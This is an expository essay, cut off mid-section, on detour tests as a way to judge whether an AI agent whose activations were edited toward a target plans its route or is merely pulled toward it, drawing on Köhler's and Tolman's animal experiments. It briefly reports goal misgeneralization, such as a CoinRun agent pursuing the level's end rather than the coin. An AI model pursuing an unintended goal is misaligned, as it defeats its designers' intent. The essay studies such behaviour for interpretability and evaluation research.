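# Detours that lead away from the target as a test of whether an edited AI agent plans

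## What is an edited target, and why is reaching it not enough?

A detour test puts an animal or a machine in a place where the only open way to a goal begins by leading away from it. Psychologists developed the method on animals. Wolfgang Köhler put food behind fences, and Edward Tolman blocked paths that his rats already knew. The test can also be used on an AI agent that has learned to find its way through mazes or games, after researchers have changed its internal numbers so that it heads for a different place. If the agent gets there, it may be pursuing the place, or the change may only pull it in that direction as long as nothing is in the way. A detour separates these two cases because a simple pull will not make an agent move away from the target. Passing the test therefore rules out a simple pull, but it does not show whether the agent planned its route.

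### Policy networks, activations and edits

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a policy network is a neural network that serves as one. It takes in an observation, such as a picture of a maze with the agent in it, and outputs a probability for each possible action. The agent draws an action from those probabilities and takes it, then the network runs again on the next observation. No part of this loop has to contain a goal or a map. Policy networks are usually trained by reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm adjusts the network's weights (the numbers it keeps from one run to the next) so that actions that brought reward become more probable.

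An activation is one of the numbers that the network computes on the way from observation to action. *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) gives the standard form for a simple network that moves an agent across a grid. Each layer takes the list of numbers h from the layer before it and computes

h′ = ReLU(Wh + b)

where W and b hold the layer's weights and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The first h is the observation itself. The entries of h′ are the layer's activations, and the next observation brings a fresh set. An activation edit slips a function g in after a layer, so that the rest of the network works on g(h′) where it would have worked on h′. W and b stay as training left them. The function can be as slight as "set this one entry to 5", and without it the old agent is back.

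An edited target is the place or object that researchers intend an agent to head for when they edit its activations. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) raised a single activation out of 32,768 in a network that steers a mouse toward cheese, and the mouse often went to the part of the maze that the edit marked. Many activation edits have no such target. *Latent Activation Editing* (2025), for example, describes edits to a trained flight policy that help groups of quadrotors avoid collisions without giving them a new destination.

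### Why researchers edit a target

The maze work was motivated by goal misgeneralization, in which a trained agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue something its designers did not intend. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on levels of the video game CoinRun in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, then moved the coin to random spots. The agent still got past enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced this problem, which suggests that it arose because the original levels did not distinguish reaching the coin from reaching the end.

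The reward in CoinRun was correct, since the agent received it for collecting coins, which is what the designers wanted. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) makes the general point that even under a correct specification, a system may coherently pursue an unintended goal if that goal agreed with the specification during training.

Langosco and colleagues also define goal misgeneralization formally. They compare how probable an agent's trajectory is under a mixture of agents, each of which optimizes some reward function, and under a mixture of "devices", policies that optimize nothing. Goal misgeneralization has occurred if the reward in the new setting is low and the trajectory is, on average, more probable under the agent mixture. This definition excludes plain incompetence, where the agent dies or gets stuck. It also means that identifying misgeneralization requires telling goal-directed movement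 from movement that only resembles it.

Agents also show consistent preferences in new settings. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) put maze agents through more than 100 different training sequences, then offered them pairs of objects in over 250 unfamiliar environments. Using one score per object for each agent, they correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often for 89.73% of held-out pairs. Preferences from an early stage of training persisted after a later stage had rewarded something else, so an agent's most recent task is not a reliable guide to what it will pursue.

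If we can't tell an agent's goal from its behaviour in training, we can look for the goal inside the network. Mini and colleagues studied a maze agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained, and found activations that appeared to track the position of the cheese. If the agent uses those activations to steer, then editing them to encode a new position should send it there. The edit didn't work everywhere, but it worked well enough for them to conclude that the network contains "retargetable goal representations".

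A successful edit is stronger evidence than a readout. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) decoded a rough map, including the goal, from the activations of GPT-OSS-20B, a language model navigating grids. They then swapped in activations from a grid where the goal or the agent was elsewhere. Swapping one layer at a time did not change the model's next action in any of 456 runs; only swapping all layers at once did. A layer can therefore contain information without that layer's copy determining the action. A successful edit shows that the edited numbers affect where the agent goes, but not how. The agent might use a mark at a new location to compute a route there, or the mark might only bias the next step toward it.

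### Four explanations for one arrival

An edited agent that reaches its target may have got there by local attraction, which means choosing whichever step brings it nearer to the target in a straight line, whatever lies between. William James described this pattern in 1890 in *The Principles of Psychology*, which The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren* quotes. Iron filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet's poles, they press against it for ever without passing round its edge. Romeo also moves toward Juliet in a straight line, but if a wall blocks him, he finds another way. With the lover, James wrote, "it is the end which is fixed", while the path may vary. Romeo's behaviour is pursuit, which means choosing steps because they lead to the target, including steps that first increase the distance to it.

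Trained agents show some signs of being drawn toward objects as if by a magnet. Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse reached a fork and had to choose between the cheese and the corner where cheese used to be. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the choice even after they controlled for the number of steps. GPT-OSS-20B showed a similar but small effect. When Arghal and colleagues left a useless key in the grid, 97.2% of the model's moves were still optimal, but three quarters of the rest went toward the key.

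A cruder possibility is a general shift in preferred direction. The edit may have made "east" more probable everywhere, and the target happened to lie to the east. Such an agent would have no target at all. This too has a precedent, because further experiments by Langosco and colleagues supported "move right" over "move to the wall" as the description of what their CoinRun agent had learned.

Another possible explanation is learned sensitivity to path distance, the number of steps on the shortest open route to the target. The network might estimate this distance, and the agent might take whichever step lowers it without considering a sequence of moves. Arghal and colleagues decoded path distance from GPT-OSS-20B's activations with an average error of about three steps. This is some evidence for the explanation, but the readout was rough, accounting for less than half of the variance, and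 the study did not show that the model uses path distance to choose its moves.

Finally, the agent may have planned, which means that it formed possible future sequences of actions, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and let these plans influence what it did. This definition follows Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, who studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. Earlier definitions in reinforcement learning also required an explicit model of the world that the agent could consult, like the one in the game-playing program MuZero. Bush and colleagues' agent has no such model, so they required only that it predict consequences somehow.

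All three conditions concern events inside the agent, so Bush and colleagues did not base their argument on behaviour. Agents of the type they studied excel at Sokoban and solve more levels if they get extra time before the first move, but complicated learned rules of thumb might produce both effects.

Local attraction and path-distance sensitivity produce different results, but both require the agent to look only one step ahead. They differ in which number the agent lowers. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) uses the term "single-step greedy policy" for a rule that optimizes the immediate outcome and ignores what follows.

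If the agent is on an open floor with the target three squares to its east, local attraction and an eastward shift both move it east. Path-distance sensitivity produces the same moves, because with nothing in the way each step east shortens the route by one step. A planner that compares routes will also choose the straight one. An observer therefore can't tell from the agent's track which of these four explanations is correct.

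Starting the agent east of the target tests for an eastward shift without walls, because the shift would carry the agent the wrong way. But no choice of starting square can separate the other three explanations. On an open grid with moves in four directions, every step that reduces the straight-line distance to the target also shortens the remaining route by one step. An agent that is merely attracted to the target therefore always takes a shortest route, which a perfect planner could also have taken. Optimal moves on an open grid are also weak evidence of how an agent will behave among walls. GPT-OSS-20B made only optimal moves on grids without obstacles, but only 66.6% of its moves were optimal on the most maze-like grids.

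Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) write in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that being directed toward cheese may look the same in two systems that work in radically different ways. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A detour test does not require settling that dispute, because it compares narrower hypotheses, some of which predict different next steps once there is a wall.

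### What a wall changes

In an example grid, a corridor three squares long runs from west to east. Walls one square thick enclose it on both sides and at the east end. The west end is open, and open floor surrounds the walls. The agent stands on the corridor's middle square, and the target is just beyond the east wall.

The straight-line distance between them, which ignores obstacles, is three squares. The path distance is eleven: two steps west to leave the corridor, two north to clear the side wall, five east and two south. A step east would cut the straight-line distance to two but raise the path distance to twelve. A step west would make the straight-line distance four and the path distance ten. An away step is a step on the shortest open route that increases the straight-line distance to the target. The first four steps of this route are away steps. A detour layout is an arrangement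 of obstacles, like this corridor, in which every open route to the target begins with away steps, leaving aside routes that double back on themselves.

Here the explanations part company.

| Explanation | On the open floor | First move in the corridor | Result in the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local attraction | Arrives | East | Stays at the end wall |
| Eastward shift | Arrives | East | Stays at the end wall |
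| Path-distance sensitivity | Arrives | West | Arrives |
| Planning | Arrives | West | Arrives |

Barring luck, local attraction cannot make an agent leave the corridor, round the wall and reach the target. The first move alone would be weak evidence of planning, because an edit that happened to bias the agent towards west would also produce it, but the agent would then keep going west.

Path-distance sensitivity and planning have identical rows in the table. Both are forms of pursuit, in which the agent goes west because west leads to the target, but an agent with a good enough count of the remaining steps doesn't need to form or compare plans. A pass therefore rules out local attraction but doesn't distinguish planning from path-distance sensitivity. Evidence that favours planning has to come from elsewhere, such as the network's internals, where Bush and colleagues looked for it.

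Failure to reach the target can also have more than one explanation. An agent that stays at the end wall may be under local attraction, or it may be a poor navigator that would have stayed there even if the real object had been beyond the wall. Arghal and colleagues argue that this problem affects behavioural tests in general, because an agent can have the goal the researchers supposed and still fail consistently because of limited ability.

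## What did Köhler's fence experiments show?

Köhler's *The Mentality of Apes* (1925) describes experiments he carried out at a research station on Tenerife, most of them in the first half of 1914. He wanted to find out whether chimpanzees behave intelligently, and he based his test on how people ordinarily use the word. Animals that rely on sight go straight toward food without having to learn to, so nobody considers a straight approach intelligent. But people tend to speak of intelligence when an animal takes a roundabout path because the obvious one is blocked. In all his experiments, Köhler therefore closed the direct path, left an indirect one open, and let the animal survey the situation.

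*The detour paradigm in animal cognition* (Kabadayi, Bobrowicz and Osvath, 2017) identifies two forerunners of Köhler. Leonard Hobhouse tested dogs that could see their owner through a window but had to use the door to reach him. Edward Thorndike put wire or glass between chickens or fish and the place they were heading for.

### Dogs, hens, a child and chimpanzees

For one layout, Köhler fenced off a square of ground beside a house. This left a passage one metre wide and two metres long between the fence and the wall, with a railing closing one end. He led a dog to the closed end and fed her there, facing the railing. When she had nearly finished, he put more food on the other side. To reach it, she first had to go back down the passage, away from the food. She seemed to hesitate briefly, then turned 180 degrees and ran out of the passage and round the fence in one smooth curve.

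Köhler also tested a girl of fifteen months who had been walking alone for only a few weeks. He put her in a dead end two metres long and one and a half wide and showed her an attractive object beyond the partition. She first pushed against the partition, then looked round slowly, let her eyes run along the dead end, laughed, and trotted round to it. Her first move was the one that local attraction predicts, so a scorer who looked only at that move would have missed that she solved the problem a moment later without help.

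Hens did much worse. When they saw food through a wire fence, they ran up against it and rushed from side to side, even if they already knew the fence and most of the way round. Sometimes this brought a hen to a spot from which the remaining route was short. Some hens then ran round at once, while others kept zigzagging. Köhler's hens managed only detours that were nearly straight, and he concluded that they apparently could not solve a detour that began by leading away from the food.

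Ordinary fences were no use for testing chimpanzees, which go round obstacles every day, across the ground, over trees or along the underside of a roof. Köhler made the task harder by hanging a basket of fruit and stones from the wire roof of their playground and swinging it so that it nearly touched a scaffold at the end of each swing. One chimpanzee, Grande, jumped at it from the ground and missed. Chica watched quietly, then ran to the scaffold, waited with outstretched arms and caught the basket. The whole trial took about a minute. When Köhler changed the point that the basket approached, the animals climbed to the new place instead of the one where they had succeeded before, so they were probably not just following a habit of going to a certain spot.

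In another test, Köhler took a chimpanzee called Sultan into a room with a high window, threw a banana out and closed the shutter. By the time Köhler turned round, Sultan was already leaving. He went through the door, along a corridor and through a second door to the ground below the window. Sultan could not see the banana or most of the route from the room, but he knew the building. The dog solved a similar problem after jumping once at the window pane.

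Knowledge of a place can therefore substitute for seeing it, but the animal needs one or the other. Köhler distinguished his tests from the mazes that American psychologists were using, where an animal could not see the layout. The first escape from such a maze has to be by chance, so the experiment measures what the animal learns from that escape. Tolman later combined the two approaches by letting rats learn a set of paths and then blocking one.

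### Why a start in the wrong direction was informative

Köhler considered the parts of a detour separately. The last part, in which the animal grabs the food, makes sense on its own. But when a dog begins a detour by running back down a passage, she gets farther from her food, which makes sense only as part of a route that ends there. Köhler argued that if the first part is a disadvantage on its own, it cannot arise intelligently on its own, so the animal must plan the whole route before taking the first step.

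Köhler was arguing against the theory that animals solve problems by accident. According to this theory, an animal makes various movements that come naturally to it, some of them happen to add up to a solution, and success makes the animal more likely to repeat that sequence. He observed that the theory also depends on a built-in tendency to move roughly toward the goal, which narrows the range of accidental movements. In a detour, that tendency is often useless or pushes the animal the wrong way.

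Köhler's argument works well against the explanation that the animal is drawn directly toward the target at each step, but it does not establish that the animal has the whole route in mind. An animal sensitive to the remaining distance along the path would have a reason to take each step away from the target, because each step would shorten that distance.

There is better evidence for the more modest claim that a detour is hard because it starts in the wrong direction. It comes from Köhler's experiments in which chimpanzees had to move fruit around a barrier instead of going around one themselves. A chimpanzee called Nueva sat behind bars with a stick. A banana lay in front of her in a shallow square tray, 45 centimetres from the bars. The tray had walls on three sides and was open on the side farthest from her, so she had to push the banana away from herself, out of the tray, and then bring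 it round. She began by pulling it toward her until it stuck at the near wall. Then she suddenly put the stick on the other side of the banana and pushed it away with careful little jabs until it was out. But on later trials she went back to pulling first, even after solving the problem several times.

Grande failed at the same task and beat the tray in a rage. Köhler then turned the tray until it opened to the side, and she solved it at once. As he turned it back in stages, she pushed the banana farther and farther away from herself, until she could solve the original version too. Tercera, another chimpanzee, also failed until the tray opened to the side. None of these apes had trouble walking or climbing round an obstacle. The task was harder the more directly the first push had to lead away from the animal, which fits what Köhler saw in hens.

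### Köhler's criterion for a real solution

An animal that runs about in front of a fence for long enough may reach the end of it by luck and see a clear path to the food. Köhler therefore looked at how the animal moved as well as whether it reached the food. In a real solution, the animal goes from start to goal in one continuous run. In a lucky one, it stops and starts, and its separate movements, each with its own direction and speed, form a route only when an observer adds them together.

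Real solutions often have a visible beginning too. The dog stopped and then spun round, and the child's face lit up. Köhler compared this to a change in the pointer of a badly installed electrical instrument, which wanders irregularly because of stray currents. Any physicist would recognize the difference if the pointer suddenly moved steadily to one mark on the scale.

His hens sometimes showed both kinds of movement in one trial. A hen would zigzag until it happened to reach a favourable spot, then run the rest of the way in a smooth curve. Köhler counted the curve as genuine, but in these trials the hen had covered the difficult part, which led away from the food, by accident. A smooth finish is therefore poor evidence of planning. The movement has to be continuous from before the first step away from the food.

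Later in the book Köhler turned this into a general test for insight. The animal must produce the solution all at once, and the solution must fit the situation as a whole. He did not think this test was a matter of taste, because he had also watched chimpanzees stack boxes. They understood that a box should go higher up but got it to stay there only by muddling around, and he said the contrast with a clear solution was striking.

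The criterion helps exclude luck, but it has limits. Köhler applied it by eye, and he deliberately reported few timings because he thought they depended too much on accidents such as an animal's mood. A smooth run can also come from practice. An adult dog has probably gone round many fences, and a habit learned by trial and error years ago would look just as continuous as a route worked out on the spot. This is why some later researchers count only an animal's first attempt. Kabadayi and colleagues report that animals in many studies improved with repeated testing, and the psychologist Clark Hull explained detours entirely by this kind of learning.

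### The dog that stayed at the fence

The dog who had run smoothly out of the passage failed to make a detour when the food was close to her. Köhler first had her stand behind a wire fence and threw food some distance beyond it. She dashed around the fence in a wide bend. He then dropped food just outside the fence, directly in front of her. This time she stayed where she was and pushed her nose against the wire again and again.

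Köhler suggested that the nearness of the food, and the dog's concentration on it through her sense of smell, had blocked the idea of the wide circle. This was a guess, and there are other possible explanations. For instance, food right behind a wire mesh might look reachable with a good push. The result also comes from only one dog, and Köhler does not say how often he repeated the trial. But whatever the mechanism, moving the food closer made her fail at a problem she had solved a little earlier. An observer who had seen only the second trial would have classed her with the hens.

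Local attraction and pursuit can therefore both describe the same animal. The dog was capable of pursuit, since she had gone the long way round for distant food, but she was also pulled straight towards food. The strength of that pull determined which of the two controlled her behaviour.

Köhler saw something similar in Sultan, who knew how to use a stick. When fruit lay outside the bars and he had no stick long enough to reach it, he tried for some time to grab it by hand. As he grew hungrier, he began to throw twigs, pebbles and blades of grass at it, which could not have helped him. Köhler concluded that a strong, unsatisfied desire makes an animal act in the direction of what it wants, with little regard for whether the action is useful.

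### What later experiments found about distance and visibility

A 2017 review by Kabadayi and colleagues counted at least 127 detour studies on at least 96 species. Köhler's observation about distance has held up well. Animals find it easier to go round a barrier when the goal is farther behind it, and the review lists evidence for this from chickens, human infants, long-tailed macaques and toads as well as from Köhler's dog.

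Junghans, Sterck and colleagues (2016) tested the effect directly in macaques. In *Defying Food*, they put a transparent plastic screen between a monkey and a raisin, which the monkey could get only by reaching through a hole on the left or right. Before every test, the monkey had to take six raisins through the holes. The researchers then placed a raisin in the middle, either 10 or 25 centimetres behind the screen. The monkeys reached straight for it within two seconds in 79% of trials with the near raisin and 14% with the far one. All the practice raisins had been near, which might have encouraged reaching for near ones, so the researchers mixed the distances in a second experiment with other monkeys. Those monkeys reached straight for the near raisin in 95% of trials and the far one in 48%.

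These results show that nearness strengthens the urge to reach, even in animals that have just practised the alternative. They don't show that distance made the monkeys better at detours, because the far raisin was difficult or impossible to get through the holes, and a monkey that made no attempt counted as having resisted.

Seeing the goal usually makes a detour harder, as being near it does. Kabadayi and colleagues report that cats, chickens, dogs, mice and human infants have all done better with an opaque barrier than with a nearly identical transparent one, though they also cite an exception. Some researchers call the visible goal a "perceptual magnet". In *Perceptual and motivational aspects of detour behaviour in young chicks*, Regolin (1994) found that two-day-old chicks trying to reach other chicks got round a barrier faster when it hid their companions better and when their companions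 were farther away.

Chicks have also done things that Köhler's hens could not. Regolin, Vallortigara and Zanforlin (1995), in *Object and spatial representations in detour problems by chicks*, raised chicks alone with a small red cylinder, which the birds came to treat as a companion. On their second day, each chick was put in a corridor with a barred window at one end and could see a similar cylinder through it. The only exits were openings halfway along the two sides, so to leave, the chick had to turn away from the window and lose sight of the cylinder. Once outside, it could turn toward the cylinder's side of the box or the opposite side. Five of the 25 chicks did not leave the corridor within the ten minutes allowed. Of the 20 that did, 18 turned toward the cylinder's side on their first attempt.

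This is good evidence that chicks remember where a hidden goal is, but weaker evidence that they left the corridor to reach it. The females took more than four minutes on average and the males seven, and Regolin and colleagues think that finding the openings depended largely on how much a chick moved about. By Köhler's criterion, the part of the route that led away from the goal may have been luck. The chicks made the correct turn afterwards, when their route no longer did so. Robots without any internal map have since done about as well in a copy of this test.

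Young chickens can also manage some detours. Dewulf, Garcia-Co and colleagues (2025), in *Do ecological valid stop signals aid detour performance?*, tested 60 chickens with food behind a barred panel, and the birds got round it in about eight seconds on average. But they had practised with an opaque panel, and going round a single short panel requires a swerve more than a retreat, which Köhler's hens could also manage. The experiment did not confirm an earlier finding that chicks have more trouble with vertical bars than with horizontal ones, so the effect of bar direction is less well supported than that of distance.

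### Knowing the way and failing to take it

Many psychologists now attribute such failures to poor inhibition, which is difficulty holding back an action one is strongly inclined to make. In a detour, that action is going straight for the food. On this view, an animal can know the way round but fail to take it because it can't stop itself from taking the direct route. Kabadayi and colleagues call this a mismatch between knowing and acting.

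An animal may know the way around a barrier and still fail to hold back from reaching straight for the food. Researchers commonly test for this by teaching the animal the detour first. They put food in an opaque cylinder that is open at both ends and let the animal learn to reach in from the side. Then they swap in a transparent cylinder of the same shape. The correct movement hasn't changed, so if the animal now bumps into the front, ignorance of the route is not a good explanation. Young ravens make this kind of error until they are about ten weeks old, and human infants make similar errors with transparent barriers in their first year.

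Experiments on brain damage suggest that holding back and knowing what to do are partly separate abilities. Marmosets with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, at the front of the brain just above the eyes, did badly with a transparent box but succeeded after long training on an opaque one. Marmosets with damage farther to the side of the frontal lobe learned the detour with the opaque box but could not transfer it to the transparent one.

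Köhler's tray experiment supports the same conclusion. More than once, while Sultan was struggling to get his banana out, it happened to bounce toward the open side, and he immediately pushed it the rest of the way out and brought it round. Yet on the next trial he would start in the wrong direction again. He could evidently complete the route whenever an accident started it. Köhler inferred that some strong force kept Sultan from thinking of the first step.

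Poor inhibition doesn't explain every failure, though. An animal that has never met glass may not know that it is solid. Dewulf and colleagues argue that stopping an action begins with noticing a reason to stop, so an animal may run into a barrier because it did not notice it. Visible food also doesn't always slow an animal down. Hope, Jacobson and colleagues (2026), in *Asian elephants (Elephas maximus) demonstrate inhibitory control in a detour task*, taught 16 elephants to reach round an opaque box, then gave them a transparent one with holes in the front that let out the smell of the food. The elephants found the opening no more slowly than before. This could mean that they are good at holding back, or that the sight and smell of the food did not tempt them much. When the researchers moved the opening to another side, the average time to find it rose from about two seconds to eight, which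 suggests that the elephants had more trouble abandoning a learned movement than resisting visible food.

Failing a detour therefore does not prove that an animal or a machine cannot plan. It might have worked out the route correctly but not followed it, because the pull toward the goal influenced its movements more than the plan did. Since this explanation could be given for any failure, it needs independent support. The best support is a success by the same subject in the same layout when the pull is weaker. Köhler had this evidence for his dog, but not for the hens that kept running into the wire.

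An activation edit could keep an AI agent stuck at a wall, as the nearby food kept the dog at the fence. Even if the agent's network contains everything it needs to find a way round, a strong edit might make the step toward the edited target the most probable one at every square. Researchers can check for this by repeating the test with weaker versions of the edit, much as Köhler threw the food farther from the fence.

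## What did Tolman add by blocking a known path?

Köhler made animals turn away from food that they could see or had just seen. Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik instead tested rats that already knew three routes to a food box, in an experiment published in 1930 as *"Insight" in Rats*. A barrier closed the best route, and the rats had to choose between the other two. In one position the barrier left both of these open, but in another it also closed one of them.

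### Three paths and a shared stretch

All three paths began at the same junction. Path 1 was the shortest and path 3 the longest. Path 2 joined path 1 partway to the food, so the two shared a stretch that path 3 bypassed. A barrier at point A, before path 2 joined, closed only path 1, while a barrier at point B, on the shared stretch, closed paths 1 and 2.

Martinet, Sheynikhovich and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model*, repeated the procedure with simulated rats. The original maze measured about 1.2 by 1.55 metres. Their schedule, modelled on Tolman and Honzik's, had 12 runs a day for 14 days. On the first day, each simulated rat had to take each path once, then explored freely for nine runs and came to prefer path 1.

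On each of the next 13 days, the animal made twelve runs, ten of them with a barrier at A. The two runs without a barrier kept up its preference for path 1. On the other ten, doors kept paths 2 and 3 shut until the animal had run up path 1, met the barrier and come back to the junction. The doors then opened and it chose between the two paths. By the end of training, the animal had turned back from a barrier 130 times, and each time path 2 had been a shorter way to the food than path 3.

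On day 15 the barrier was at B. The animal ran up path 1, met the barrier farther along than usual and returned to the junction. If it did what had worked before, it would take path 2 and reach the same barrier again.

| Barrier | Open paths | Choice based on past preference | Choice that allows for the shared stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 2 and 3 | Path 1 | Path 1 |
| At A | 2 and 3 | Path 2 | Path 2 |
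| At B | 3 | Path 2 | Path 3 |

Singer, Abroms and Zentall (2006), in *Formation of a Simple Cognitive Map by Rats*, report that Tolman and Honzik's real rats chose path 2 when the barrier stood before the point where path 2 rejoined path 1. The rats went directly to path 3 when the barrier stood beyond that point.

Tolman and Honzik's rats preferred path 2 when the barrier was at A, so a general liking for path 3 does not explain why they took it when the barrier was at B. This comparison is needed because an animal might choose a long path for reasons unrelated to the barrier. In *Early Failures Benefit Subsequent Task Performance*, for example, 14 mice lost their favourite route through a maze, and 11 eventually settled on an outer route with fewer choice points instead of the second shortest one.

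The first of the seven runs with the barrier at B matters most, because a rat that did not know path 2 was shut could take it once, meet the barrier, and choose path 3 on the other six. It would then have chosen path 3 on 86% of its runs through ordinary learning. Martinet and colleagues report averages over the test runs for their simulated rats, and such an average cannot by itself show that an animal worked out the answer in advance.

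### Why remembered distances are not enough

An agent that is sensitive to path distance can get round one of Köhler's fences. A rat with the same sensitivity can choose path 3, but only if its distances are up to date. Suppose that path 1 takes 10 steps from the junction, path 2 takes 15 and path 3 takes 25. An agent that learned these distances during training, and has just found path 1 blocked, will choose path 2 because 15 is less than 25. To choose path 3, it must also change its estimate for path 2, even though it met the barrier on path 1.

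A dog that has often gone round a particular fence could do so again using remembered distances, because they are still correct. Tolman and Honzik blocked a known path, which made one of the remembered distances wrong. Their design can therefore expose an agent that has memorized the distance to the food along each path but does not revise those distances when the maze changes.

In *Solving the detour problem in navigation*, Spiers and Gilbert (2015) describe a similar distinction between two ways of controlling movement. A "model-free" system stores associations between situations and actions, which takes little computation but adapts poorly when a path closes. A "model-based" system uses a representation of the paths and can search them for the shortest one still open. Tolman favoured an explanation of the second type, and later called the rats' internal representation of the maze a "cognitive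 map".

### What psychologists offered in place of insight

Other psychologists also took up the question of insight. *Comparative cognition in the 1930s* (Dewsbury, 2000) lists a 1936 paper by Fred Keller and L. M. Hill and a 1937 paper by Zing-Yang Kuo alongside Tolman and Honzik's among the decade's studies of cognitive maps. Kuo's title, *Forced Movement or Insight?*, gave forced movement as a rival explanation. C. M. Harsh also published a paper on disturbance and insight in rats in 1937.

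Clark Hull accepted the finding but explained it by habit. Hull (1934), in *The Concept of the Habit-Family Hierarchy and Maze Learning*, proposed that animals have families of habits, each a set of action sequences that start from the same situation and lead to the same result. For instance, a walker who meets a pool of water on a footpath can go round it to the left or the right. The animal prefers the shorter sequences in a family, and what it learns from using one transfers to the rest.

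According to Hull, the effect of a discouraging experience can transfer too. When a barrier stops a rat on the shared stretch, the rat becomes less inclined to enter the path it used. Some of this inhibition passes to path 2, which leads into the same stretch. If path 2 becomes unattractive enough, the rat takes path 3 without having worked out that path 2 is blocked.

Hull gave the experiment only a few sentences, and they don't make clear why a barrier at A should put the rat off path 1 but not path 2, which leads into the shared stretch wherever the barrier is. The training may explain the difference, since the rats had repeatedly found food by taking path 2 after meeting the barrier at A. But that training should also make path 2 attractive on the first run with the barrier at B, and Hull did not show that the transferred inhibition would be strong enough to overcome this attraction.

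The model by Martinet and colleagues explains both choices more directly. It represents each place in the maze with a group of artificial neurons. A signal starts at the food and spreads from place to place along the connections the animal has learned, weakening at each step. The simulated rat moves in the direction the strongest signal comes from. A barrier stops the signal as well as the rat. With the barrier at A, the signal still reaches the junction along path 2, but with the barrier at B, it can arrive only along path 3. In that second condition, the 40 simulated rats chose path 3 significantly more often than path 2.

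Martinet and colleagues call this planning because the spreading signal searches a map of the maze for a route. But the signal's strength at any place also indicates the path distance from there to the food. Passing Tolman and Honzik's test therefore rules out fixed, remembered distances, but not every form of sensitivity to path distance.

In the model, an animal can also fail the test after learning how the maze is connected. When Martinet and colleagues made the maze four times as large, they tested some simulated rats without the neurons that represented whole corridors. The signal in these rats had to pass through more places and faded into background noise, and the rats showed no significant preference between paths 2 and 3.

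The 1930 experiment still shows that rats that preferred path 2 when the barrier closed only path 1 switched to path 3 when it closed paths 1 and 2. This is good evidence that the barrier's position affected their choice between paths 2 and 3. It is weaker evidence for insight, because Hull's explanation and the spreading signal both lead to the same choice.

### The shortcut experiment of 1946

Tolman and Honzik's rats had used path 3 before, so the experiment did not test whether they could find a new route. In *Studies in Spatial Learning. I. Orientation and the Short-Cut* (1946), Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish trained 56 rats to cross a round table, run through an alley and follow a path with several turns to food. They then blocked the alley and placed 12 long, straight paths and six shorter ones around the table. Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 took the path that ended about ten centimetres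 from the former entrance to the food box. If the rats had spread evenly over the long paths, four or five would have taken each one.

Local attraction would produce the same choice, because the correct path pointed at the food. There was also a lamp just behind the food box. Tolman and colleagues replied that if the rats had just run toward the light, many should have taken the paths on either side of the correct one, and only five did. This is a fair reply to the suggestion that the rats had learned a crude habit of approaching light, but it doesn't address a pull toward where the rats remembered the food being, which would also favour the most direct path.

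By Tolman and colleagues' definition, a hungry rat expects food at a place if, when its trained path is blocked and others are available, it runs down the one that points directly there. An edited agent that is only drawn toward its target would also take the path that points directly at it.

This result is also less secure than the 1930 result. Kim (2022), in *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, reports that several later studies failed to replicate it. Better-controlled tests exist. In the main experiment by Singer and colleagues, rats had to choose between two new alleys without seeing the markings that had distinguished the maze's arms in training. On the first test, 15 of 20 took the alley to the box that used to contain food. But that alley also led straight toward the remembered food, so this experiment does not separate attraction from pursuit either.

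### Leaving the goal and working out which routes are shut

Köhler's fence and Tolman's barrier are difficult for different reasons. Spiers and Gilbert write that an animal with a blocked path must detect the change, hold back the action it had planned and select another. Köhler's dog had only one way out of her passage, so she didn't have to compare routes, but she did have to turn her back on the food. Tolman and Honzik's rats also had to turn back, but they had practised this many times and had few other options at the barrier, so we can infer little from their retreat. Their choice of path at the junction is more informative.

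Rats are drawn toward food, as Köhler's hens were when they stayed at the wire. Hull cites experiments by John Dashiell and by Tolman and Honzik in which rats entered blind alleys that pointed toward the food more often than ones that pointed away from it. He expected these errors to become more frequent early in training, as the rats learned where the food was, and to decline only after repeated frustration at the closed ends. An animal that knows where its goal is may therefore make more of these errors than one that doesn't.

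Norman Maier combined the two difficulties in a 1929 experiment, which Graziano (1956) describes in *A Gestalt Versus a Stimulus Response Analysis of Reasoning in the Rat*. Maier let rats explore a table, practise climbing over a wall and learn a path to food from a box elsewhere in the apparatus. He then put each rat beside the food, with a wire cage in the way. The rat had to leave the food, climb the wall, go to the box and take the path from there. It had learned the parts of this route separately and had never run them together. All the rats first tried to get past the cage, but all eventually solved the problem.

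Maier called this reasoning, but Dewsbury reports that Wolfe and Spragg repeated his experiments in 1934 and concluded that ordinary learning could account for the solutions. Maier's test still requires more of an animal than going round a familiar fence, because the animal must both resist the nearby food and join up pieces of a route.

A version of Tolman's test could be useful for an edited agent that receives a picture of the whole maze at every step. Such an agent would not need to run up path 1 to find the barrier. Researchers could start it at the junction, put the edited target where the food was, and move the barrier from A to B. Moving the barrier doesn't change the straight-line distance from any square to the target, so local attraction predicts the same first step in both cases. If the agent switches from path 2 to path 3 across many mazes of this kind, its first step must depend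 on which routes are open farther on.

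## When does following a gradient get stuck, and when does it go round?

Local attraction and sensitivity to path distance are the same rule applied to different numbers. Suppose that every open square of a grid has a number, and call the whole set of numbers a field. An agent follows the field's gradient downhill if it always moves to the neighbouring square with the lowest number. LaValle (2020), in *Navigation functions*, writes the rule as

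u* = argmin φ(f(x, u))

Here x is the agent's present square, f(x, u) is the square that action u leads to, and φ assigns that square a number. The agent chooses the action u* that makes this number smallest. The rule needs no memory, and whether it takes an agent round a wall depends on φ.

### A pocket in a wall

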